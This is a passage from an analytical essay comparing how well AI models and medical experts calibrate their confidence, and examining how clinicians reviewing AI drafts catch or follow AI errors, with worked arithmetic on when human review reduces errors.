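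The Decoder concludes that the models "still lack any sense of their own limits", but it also describes Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as the best at identifying which cases to hand to a human. The index behind that description also measures how reliable a model's own answers are and how many cases it handles alone, so a model could score well without being especially good at recognising its limits.

### Skin photographs

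*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) compared three low- or mid-priced models with dermatologists on photographs patients took of their own skin. Three dermatologists had reviewed each of the 318 cases, listing up to three diagnoses and rating their confidence in each from 1 to 5, and the models did the same.

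The models' confidence averaged 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5 across all the diagnoses they listed, and the dermatologists' averaged 2.65. Nobody knew for certain what the patients had, so these averages don't show that the models were overconfident. Dolphin and Knowles counted a model's diagnosis as right if at least one of the three dermatologists had listed it. Even by this generous standard, only 47% of the diagnoses that GPT-4o-mini rated 5 were right, and 67% of those that Gemini 3 Flash rated 5. The study has no comparable figure for the dermatologists' top ratings, so it can't show whose confidence was the better guide to accuracy.

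All three models' diagnoses were more likely to match when the models gave them higher confidence ratings. But this could mean only that a model's first choice for a patient was better than its third choice, which it rated lower. A hospital can use first-choice confidence to decide which patients need a second opinion only if it varies between patients, and here it hardly did. The models' first-choice confidence averaged 4.1 to 4.2, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5. Its correlation with the dermatologists' confidence on the same cases was between 0.05 and 0.18.

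Dolphin and Knowles conclude that nobody should use these ratings to decide which cases go to a doctor. The nearly constant ratings support this conclusion better than the weak correlations do. The cases that are hard for a model might differ from those that are hard for dermatologists, so the correlations could be low even if the model were good at identifying its own errors. Dolphin and Knowles also left out the developers' most capable models because of the cost.

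### Faces, and a human figure that measures something else

*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) compares AI models with the general public instead of experts. The researchers showed 19 models 198 portraits and asked whether each was a real photograph or AI-generated. In an earlier study, 1,667 adults had each judged 20 portraits from the same collection.

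Most of the 14 models the researchers tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 points. Of the five they tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by only 0.1 points, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by about 6. These two models were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, by 8.5 and 9.3 points respectively, compared with less than 2 points for most of the June models. So the confidence of the best models became much more informative in about a month, at least on this task.

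In the study, people's confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.38, but this figure compares people with one another. Each person rated their overall ability once, in a survey after the test. Suppose Anna rates herself 90 and gets 18 portraits right, while Ben rates himself 60 and gets 14 right. The higher rating goes with the higher score, but both may have no idea which of their answers were wrong. The models, by contrast, rated every answer separately. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this difference and describe the contrast between people and models as qualitative.

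The paper's full title adds that the models have not overtaken people in "their calibration", which here refers to the cut-off for calling a face AI-generated, not to how well confidence matches accuracy. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI portraits but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI. As a group, people made the two kinds of mistake about equally often. But a group average can look balanced even if half the group is too suspicious and the other half too trusting, so comparing it with single models is hardly fair.

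*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, and two of them got better Brier scores than the only human tester. One person is a very weak baseline, and a Brier score also improves when the test-taker knows more answers.

### The claim that language models lack metacognition

*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaMedQA, a test that includes medical exam questions with no correct option and questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Models that did well on ordinary questions often failed to recognise these. The test had no human group, so it doesn't show how many doctors would have recognised them.

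Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) reach a similar view by argument in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They reason that a language model picks each next piece of text by how probable it is given the preceding text, whether the result is true or false. People check their judgements against the world, but in their account a model has no equivalent, only "forced confidence". They argue that a larger model would write more plausibly but would still be unable to check itself.

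If that were the full explanation, a model's confidence should be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In older models the difference was indeed small. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 1,965 questions based on licensing exams in five specialties. For each question, the models divided 100% confidence among the four options. The table shows results for four of the models.

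| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | When right | When wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Less accurate models tended to state higher confidence, so a hospital that chose a model by its stated confidence would tend to pick a worse one. Qwen2-7B stated slightly higher confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

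Omar and colleagues judge GPT-4o's gap of 5.4 points too small to guide clinical decisions reliably. But the French physicians who judged headache cases had a gap of 4 points, and Lakhlifi and colleagues credited them with "relatively good insight". The two scales differ, since the physicians could not report confidence below 50%. Even so, a gap of about this size should be interpreted the same way for doctors and AI.

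Newer evidence is more favourable to the models. Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios, which adjust for how well a model does the task. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Mistral model on simple language tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative, with at least 10,000 judgements per task. Every M-ratio was above 0.5, and some were close to the ideal value of 1. The physicians' M-ratio was about 0.6, but they were judging headaches, which is a very different task.

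Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, tested gpt-4.1-nano, a small older model from OpenAI, on invented patients who had either probable Alzheimer-type dementia or memory problems caused by depression. The model got 93.5% of the diagnoses right, and its AUROC2 was 0.876, which is high. Its confidence also fell when important information was missing. But the AUROC2 rests on only 7 wrong answers out of 108, all from different versions of at most six vignettes. The study had no human group either.

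Nazzal also found a type of patient for which the model was overconfident. When the evidence moderately favoured dementia but some signs pointed to depression, the model was right 44% of the time but 73% confident. Overall it was underconfident by 15 points, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed this.

These results are compatible because they concern different abilities. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) argues that telling right answers from wrong ones, noticing that the right option is missing and recognising an unanswerable question may not occur together. A model could rank its answers well by how likely they are to be right and still choose an option when all four are wrong. Multiple-choice exams don't reveal this weakness because they always include a right answer, but a doctor's first list of possible diagnoses can easily omit the true one.

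The evidence therefore contradicts the claim that language models have no metacognition, at least if metacognition means confidence that carries information about accuracy. It doesn't show that their confidence is informative enough to rely on, or that they will revise it sensibly. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models that kept a diagnosis as new information arrived grew more confident in it, whether or not the diagnosis was correct. Similarly, useless extra details made doctors more confident.

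Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how informative a model's confidence is. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested two versions of Meta's Llama model that were each right about 95% of the time, but one had an expected calibration error of 12 points and the other 4. Medical training doesn't reliably help either. In the Spanish exam study, a medically trained version of Google's Gemma model was less overconfident than the ordinary version, but it was also less accurate and no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

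### What a fair comparison needs

To compare an expert's confidence with a model's, researchers need to give both the same cases and the same confidence scale, let both decline to answer, and score both the same way. Only RadLE 2.0 appears to meet all four conditions.

| Test | Same cases | Same confidence scale | Right to decline | Same scoring of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadLE 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Both | Yes |
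| Skin photographs | Yes | Yes | Only for unusable images | No, only the models' |
| Portraits | Same collection | No | Neither | No |
| Spanish exam | Yes | No, candidates gave none | Candidates only | No |

The Spanish exam shows why the right to decline has to come with the same penalties. A right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a blank scores zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. The researchers calculated afterwards that leaving blanks would never have raised scores, because even the models' least confident answers were right more than a quarter of the time.

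The models may still have had useful doubts. If a model can identify a group of questions on which it is right only 40% of the time, it should still answer them all on the Spanish exam, for an average gain of 0.6 points each. In RadLE 2.0, answering the same questions at full confidence would lose an average of 2 points each. Recognising doubtful cases like these therefore helps a good deal in RadLE 2.0 but not at all on the Spanish exam. For a fair test, everyone also has to know the scoring rule beforehand. Human candidates in Spain know the penalty, but the models' prompt didn't include it.

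Even when all four conditions hold, differences in skill can look like differences in self-knowledge, because AUROC2 tends to be lower for the less skilled expert or model. The M-ratio can't correct for this with open diagnoses like those in RadLE, but researchers can compare experts and models that have about the same accuracy, such as the radiologists and Gemini 3 Pro.

The comparison should also include enough experts to show how much they vary, because a model could match the average physician and still fall well short of the best.

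### Whether matching the experts is enough

If a future model matched the radiologists on every measure of confidence, there would be a good case for accepting that as sufficient. Hospitals already rely on doctors who sometimes misjudge their own accuracy, and a patient who gets the same quality of judgement from a machine is no worse off. A hospital that demanded more of the model than of its doctors might reject a system that would shorten waiting times without reducing safety. Parity also gives hospitals a standard they can test, without having to agree on what counts as "good enough".

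But parity is only as good a standard as the experts themselves. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (2026, in Hebrew), from the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and Rambam hospital in which professionals read difficult X-rays. They got about 37% right but remained very confident. A model that was 80% confident and 37% accurate on those X-rays would have reached parity, but nobody should want a model that overconfident. Parity also depends on which experts are chosen. In the first RadLE test, Gemini 3.0 Pro did better than the trainees but was still far behind the qualified radiologists.

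Another reason to expect more of AI than of human experts is that one model's errors can repeat at every hospital that uses it. Suppose 200 hospitals each see one patient a year with a certain unusual fracture. If one radiologist in ten would confidently miss it, about 20 patients a year are sent home with the fracture undetected. A model that confidently misses one in ten kinds of unusual fracture has the same average error rate, but it would miss this fracture in either all 200 patients or none. If it misses the fracture, a second opinion from another hospital that uses the same model won't help.

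Combining several models may not help much either. Omar and colleagues warn that if the models share the same calibration problems, combining them could strengthen their false certainty instead of correcting it.

Two hundred identical errors are also easier to notice than 20 scattered ones, provided somebody collects the outcomes from all the hospitals, and a single update can then fix them everywhere. The errors may repeat less exactly than the example assumes. When Kim and colleagues changed the example portraits in the prompt, the models' answers changed at least once on about a quarter of the images, though some of that was random variation between runs. Two hospitals with different prompts might therefore get different mistakes from the same model.

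The other reason to ask for more is that a model's miscalibration is much easier to correct than a doctor's. A developer can adjust its stated confidence as Mandel and Barnes adjusted the Canadian analysts' forecasts, but with thousands of test cases to work from. Omar and colleagues recommend a separate calibration curve for each model and medical specialty. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues did something similar with the Spanish exams. They estimated the chance that an answer was right from how often the model had been right at that level of confidence on the seven other exams. Few radiologists have a record long enough for this. If a developer can remove most of a model's average overconfidence with a table of past results, doctors' overconfidence is a weak reason to leave it in.

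A correction of this kind depends on the cases used to calculate it. Nazzal's model was underconfident by 15 points on average, so a simple correction would add 15 points to its confidence in every answer. For the patients with conflicting signs of dementia, that would raise its confidence from 73% to 88%, while its accuracy stayed at 44%. To avoid this, the developer would need data on enough such patients to detect the problem, and a way to recognise them in advance.

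Relabelling a model's confidence ratings can't improve its resolution, which is how well the ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model gives nearly every skin photograph the same rating, the hospital still won't know which patients to worry about. Average calibration is easy to fix, so it is reasonable to hold models to a stricter standard than doctors there. Matching good experts' resolution on the same cases is a demanding target, and in July the best model on RadLE 2.0 still hadn't matched the radiologists on the index that comes closest to testing resolution.

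## What happens when an expert reviews an AI's answer

A radiologist reviewing an AI system's draft goes through up to five steps. She looks at the X-ray and forms a view, or skips this and opens the draft straight away. She reads the draft, along with any confidence rating or explanation. She then compares it with what she thinks, goes back to the X-ray if something seems wrong, and accepts or overrides the draft. At any of these steps, she can miss an error that the AI hasn't flagged.

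### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
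|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives the catch rate, because rating one of the 12 cases correctly meant replacing a wrong suggestion with the right category. On average, the inexperienced radiologists caught 2 or 3 of the 12 errors and the very experienced ones caught 5 or 6.

The radiologists also rejected good advice, so they weren't simply copying the AI. When its suggestion was right, all three groups still chose a wrong category 18% to 20% of the time (their false override rate). Experience had little effect on this rate, though it strongly affected how often they corrected the AI's wrong suggestions.

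The experiment can't show how much of the drop the advice caused. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with readings done without AI. If the 12 mammograms happened to be difficult, the radiologists might have got many of them wrong anyway.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with an AI's marks and once without. Some of the marks were false, pointing to harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false marks unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. With so few readers,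 the last result rules out only a large effect on very experienced readers.

A reviewer's stage of training also seems to affect how much a wrong AI answer lowers their accuracy. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right next step for a breast patient in 84.0% of readings when the AI's estimate of her cancer risk was right, and in 67.3% when it was wrong. Accuracy dropped most among residents early in their training and stayed about the same among advanced residents.

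For diagnosis more broadly, the best comparison with unaided work comes from Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, the sample was 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. Compared with working alone, the clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate when they saw a standard AI model's predictions with explanations, but 11.3 points less accurate when the predictions came from a systematically biased model.

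Doctors who know about AI's weaknesses can still be misled by its errors. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group's recommendations contained no errors. For the other group, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

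Physicians given error-free AI recommendations got their first-choice diagnosis right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those given some flawed ones. The 76.1% covers all six cases, but the recommendations were flawed in only three. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound recommendations, it got only about 62% of the others right. Even that figure overstates how often physicians caught the AI's errors, because some never looked at its answer.

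Both groups used AI, so the trial measures how much worse participants did with bad advice than with good advice, not than with no advice. It also had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the course helped, if at all.

### Forming a view first

An expert who makes up her mind before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two, but this doesn't help if both have made the same mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to measure how often that happens. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The assistant ran in every consultation, but the physicians could see its suggestions in only some of them.

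When the AI was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't see it. On these figures, about 70% of the agreement with the AI's errors would have happened without the AI, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance. An experiment that counts every accepted error as automation bias will therefore overstate the bias, perhaps by a lot.

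The researchers chose difficult cases, so the overlap may be smaller in an ordinary clinic. Physicians who saw the suggestions also did better overall, with the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations compared with 62.3% without AI. (The company that makes the assistant is among the authors' affiliations.)

An expert who has formed an independent view may still give it up. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that a team at Seoul National University Hospital had 10 readers evaluate 100 chest imaging cases with a language model's help. In one case, the model identified a mass in the chest wall as a synovial sarcoma and described it persuasively. Four of the five readers accepted this diagnosis, but the mass was a different kind of tumour. In another case, three of five readers started with a wrong diagnosis, and all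 five settled on the right one after seeing the model's correct answer. The readers' willingness to reconsider was harmful in the first case and useful in the second, and they had no simple way to know which kind of case they were facing.

### Do explanations help?

In the Seoul study, better explanations made readers less likely to reject a right suggestion but more likely to accept a wrong one, even though an explanation lets a reviewer look for a faulty step in the reasoning. Better explanations multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 1.71, which would raise a 50% chance to 63%. Greater expertise multiplied those odds by 0.54, which would lower a 50% chance to 35%.

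In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of explanation. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. In the table, "followed" means the radiologist gave the same diagnosis as the AI's first choice.

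| What the radiologists saw | AI's first choice was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was right or wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly more than chance.

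Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians spot and correct the AI's errors, but the last column gives little support for this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when they saw the reasoning and 30.6% of the time when they saw a single diagnosis with a faulty explanation. At least part of the gain may have come from the AI being right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 when it didn't). Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong, though a different analysis, which adjusted for whether the AI was right, still favoured it.

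The ranked list did worst at protecting radiologists from a wrong first choice. This is surprising, since doctors are taught to list alternatives to avoid settling on an answer too early. Perhaps a list makes it seem that somebody has already considered the alternatives. But each format produced only four to seven wrong first choices, and not always on the same cases, so the comparison is rough.

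Explanations helped little in other studies. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, they didn't offset the harm from the biased model. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with an AI's predictions. When they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the AI, their accuracy was 88.5%, a further gain that could easily be due to chance. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations made participants more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

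### Learning to read the AI's confidence

A confidence rating is shorter than an explanation and easier to compare with results, so a reviewer might learn from experience how reliable it is. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) found that people can learn this quickly. Each of 200 people completed 50 trials. In each trial, they watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour an AI judged more common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

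People judged 55% of an overconfident AI's answers correctly in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. They did about as well with an underconfident AI. They had the most trouble with an AI that was more confident when it was wrong. Their average accuracy with that AI rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of the participants never really learned the pattern.

This is good evidence that a reviewer can correct for an AI's miscalibration under the right conditions, but radiologists rarely have those conditions. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so each person saw about 25 errors in roughly nine minutes. If an AI makes unflagged errors in 5% of its drafts, a radiologist would have to review 500 drafts, and learn whether each one was correct, to see 25 errors.

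The AI's confidence in the experiment also had excellent resolution. The overconfident version was typically about 88% sure when it was right and 50% sure when it was wrong, so people only had to learn to distrust answers with confidence below about 75%. If the AI had been 88% sure in both cases, people could not have used its confidence to spot errors, and a reviewer is in the same position when an AI doesn't flag an error.

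The AI's confidence can also change the reviewer's own confidence. Koch describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved with the confidence an AI expressed, and the effect remained after the AI was gone. Feedback weakened the effect but didn't remove it. So when a radiologist compares her confidence with the AI's, hers may already partly reflect the AI's.

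### Judging whether the AI is right

In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) asked physicians whether they thought an AI was right. Twenty physicians in Japan read the histories of 20 real patients, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. They had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses of their own. Half of the lists contained the true diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the list contained the true diagnosis.

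The physicians were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. They leaned heavily towards trusting the list, saying it contained the diagnosis in 87 of 100 judgements when it did and in 64 of 100 when it didn't. Treating these as a hit rate and a false alarm rate gives a d' of about 0.8, which means the physicians were only slightly able to tell lists that contained the diagnosis from lists that didn't.

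Making physicians think about the question didn't improve their diagnoses. The ten who answered it got 41.5% of the cases right, and the ten who didn't got 46.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. A correct judgement about the list didn't always lead to a correct diagnosis, because a doctor can be right that an AI has missed something without knowing what. When the physicians had judged the list correctly, they still found the true diagnosis only 54.5% of the time.

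The task was hard because the physicians had only a written history, with no examination or test results. Someone who can't work out the diagnosis will struggle to say whether it is on a list. The physicians were also fairly junior, and those who judged the lists had graduated about six years earlier on average. A specialist reading images in her own field might do better. But in practice a reviewer usually gets less help than these physicians did, because nobody asks her at each case whether the AI might be wrong.

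### Checking the evidence

If the comparison raises no doubt, the reviewer may not look closely at the evidence. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at those cases less often and for less time. Looking less probably caused some of the misses, but readers also spend less time on an image when they see nothing suspicious.

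Missed findings are harder to catch than false alarms. The very experienced readers who ignored false aneurysm marks could inspect each mark and decide that the feature under it was harmless. A missed cancer has no mark, so to find it the reader has to search the whole image as she would without the AI, which would use up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Reviewers can be very good at checking when they know what the answer should be. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is far better than any result in the diagnostic experiments and is the strongest evidence that human review can work.

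Checking a dictated note is a different task, though, because the doctor remembers what she said. If the software has written "ten minutes" for "16 hours", she can see the mistake on the page without solving a diagnostic problem. O'Kane and colleagues add that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Omissions also made up most of the errors in AI-drafted notes.

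In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul each edited AI drafts of discharge notes for 50 patients. One draft described a splint and dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the physicians deleted this, but the least experienced one left it in.

Six other drafts had left something out. Of 36 notes that the same physicians had written by hand for those patients, 21 had left out the same item. Song and colleagues take this to mean the items weren't very important. It could also mean that the physicians would have been poor at spotting these gaps, since they didn't think of the missing items themselves.

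The physicians' edits made the notes more concise but slightly less complete and less correct. Independent doctors rated the raw drafts 4.45 out of 5 for correctness on average, and the edited versions 4.38. The difference is tiny, and the raters didn't agree closely on correctness. But the physicians' review did not raise the average correctness score even though they knew the cases unusually well, having written up the same patients by hand about an hour earlier.

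### Accepting or overriding

A reviewer can also wrongly reject a correct answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have dismissed a right answer, while others may never have received one because they asked the model poor questions, and the scores don't distinguish between these cases.

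Koch describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to discount AI advice they should have followed. In this experiment, how well people judged their own answers seems to have affected how they handled the AI's, at least once they could see that the two disagreed.

Self-confidence also has a useful side. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Koch reviews, people with more confidence in their own abilities reported more critical thinking when they used AI, while people who trusted AI more reported less. These are self-reports, so they may partly reflect how people like to see themselves.

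### How sure are reviewers of their own checking?

A reviewer who wrongly believes she has checked an AI's answer properly will approve it instead of asking a colleague to look. Evidence on this is thin. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute in three waves of 21 to 36 people. Participants worked on four maths problems with access to ChatGPT. On the hardest, their confidence was 80.0% and their accuracy was 47.8%.

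That 32-point gap is weak evidence. The 47.8% accuracy figure comes from a single problem, which 11 of the 23 people in the last wave answered correctly. The researchers scored everyone's answers but only asked people who had used ChatGPT whether they believed the solution, so the two percentages may not cover the same people. None of the participants was reviewing work in a professional role.

People were less confident that they could prove an answer than that it was right. On the hardest problems, the difference was 13.8 points. They seem to have had some sense that their checking was weak and to have believed the answer anyway.

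Koch summarises two larger experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on how people rate their overall performance after using AI. Both used logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. In the first, people who used a language model scored about 3 points higher than an outside benchmark but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Weak performers usually overrate themselves more than strong ones on such tests, but with AI this difference shrank or disappeared.

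These self-ratings are estimates of a total score, and the participants weren't experts. But the result is one reason to be cautious about reviewers who feel they work well with AI. If the AI supplies most of the right answers, a person's impression of her performance is a poor guide to what her checking added.

### Losing the skill to check

A radiologist can only catch what the AI misses if she can read the X-ray herself, and years of working with AI may weaken that ability. In *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), Ong, Merle and colleagues compare this with aviation, where pilots who depended on automation became slower to notice problems and less ready to take over. They consider this kind of skill loss predictable, and reversible if people keep practising without the automation.

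Koch also reviews a field experiment with 994 students. Compared with students who never had a GPT-4 tutor, those who practised with one did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in later tests without it. A second version of the tutor, designed to protect learning, largely avoided the harm to test results. However, the students were learning a skill for the first time, and a specialist with twenty years of experience may lose hers more slowly or not at all.

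The most direct evidence on specialists is a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. It measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the rate in examinations without AI was 28.4% before the doctors began to use AI routinely and 22.4% afterwards. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma for every 1,000 examined.

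The observational study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. If the later patients were younger, for example, fewer of them would have had adenomas. The rate would also have fallen if doctors had begun to use AI mainly for patients at higher risk, leaving healthier ones for the unaided examinations. A heavier workload could also have lowered it. The review therefore treats the finding as a reason for further research and not as an established effect.

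Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but grown used to waiting for the AI to mark something, and so searched less actively when it was switched off. That habit might fade after a few weeks of unaided work, whereas a lost skill could take much longer to rebuild. Comparing the averages from two periods can't show which of these happened.

Patients examined with AI could still be better off overall. In a randomised trial of 685 patients described in the same review, AI assistance raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Any loss of skill would affect patients whose doctor has no AI available, and patients with a growth that the AI misses and only the doctor can find.

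## How many AI errors a reviewer can remove

A reviewer removes some of an AI's errors and adds some of her own. Let e be the share of the AI's unflagged answers that are wrong, c her catch rate and f her false override rate. Out of N answers, she corrects c × e × N errors and spoils f × (1 − e) × N right answers. If both kinds of error do equal harm, review helps only when the first number is larger than the second, which means:

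c / f > (1 − e) / e

The right-hand side is the number of right answers the AI gives for each wrong one. If that number is 14, the reviewer's catch rate must be more than 14 times her false override rate. The required ratio rises as the AI improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more right answers she could wrongly override.

A hospital can test whether a reviewer reduces the AI's errors by auditing only the answers she changed. Her review helps if those changes correct errors more often than they create them.

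### An invented example

Suppose an AI gives 900 unflagged answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a nodule, and 60 of them are wrong. The reviewer reads 80% of such X-rays correctly on her own. If her errors were independent of the AI's, she would be right on 48 of the 60. She would catch all 48 errors if she always stuck with her own answer.

But X-rays that are hard for the AI may be hard for her too. Suppose 720 of the 900 are easy and 180 are hard, and she gets 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. Her overall accuracy is still 80%. If the AI's 60 errors all fall on hard X-rays, she is right on only 24 of them. She also won't always keep her own answer when the AI disagrees. If she keeps it in 60% of those 24 cases, she catches 14.4 errors.

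She also overrides 2% of the AI's 840 right answers, which adds 16.8 errors. The total rises from 60 to 62.4, so the hospital would have had fewer errors if she had signed everything without reading it. Her catch rate of 24% is 12 times her false override rate, but it would have to be 14 times that rate for her to break even.

A false override rate of 2% is low by the standard of the experiments. At the rates of the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' mammography study (45.5% of wrong suggestions caught, 17.7% of right ones rejected), review reduces errors only if more than 28% of the AI's answers are wrong. (They were choosing between several categories, so some of these rejections were probably small shifts that would do little harm.)

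The table shows how the requirement changes with the AI's error rate. The last column is for the case where an AI error left in place does ten times as much harm as an error the reviewer adds.

| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Required c / f, equal harm | Highest f that a reviewer with c = 24% can afford | Required c / f, AI errors ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 6% | 0.4 |
| 6.7% (the example) | 14 | 1.7% | 1.4 |
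| 1% | 99 | 0.24% | 9.9 |

When the two kinds of error are not equally harmful, the required ratio is (1 − e) / (k × e), where k is the harm of an AI error left in place divided by the harm of an error the reviewer adds. In the example, review does as much good as harm when k is about 1.17. If the AI's errors are missed nodules and the reviewer's are unnecessary scans, k may well be 10 or more, and her review does more good than harm. But k might be one-tenth if the AI's errors are false alarms and hers are dismissed cancers, and she would then need a ratio of 140.

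The same radiologist can therefore reduce errors by checking the AI's negative results and add errors by checking its positive ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists using AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. Later scans supported the radiologists more often when they diagnosed a clot the AI had not reported than when they rejected one it had reported. Yet they overrode negative results less often than positive ones. Later scans are an imperfect check because not every patient has one.

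With the example's catch and false override rates, review adds more errors than it removes when fewer than 7.7% of the AI's answers are wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule for showing that an AI's error rate is low enough to skip review. If review is unnecessary below an error rate of q, someone should check about 3/q answers and find no errors before skipping it. For a rate of 1%, that is 300 answers. In the paper's test, 140 error-free drafts showed only that the error rate was probably below 2.1%.

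### Which disagreements become overrides

In the example, the reviewer disagrees with the AI on 168 X-rays. She is right on 24 and the AI is right on 144. Her calibration matters here because she has to decide in which of these cases to override the AI.

If the reviewer's errors were independent of the AI's, she should override the AI only when her own chance of being right, p, is higher than the AI's, which is 93.3%. The chance that she is right and the AI is wrong, p × 6.7%, is larger than the chance of the reverse, (1 − p) × 93.3%, only when p is above 93.3%. If p is 80%, she is right in only 22% of their disagreements.

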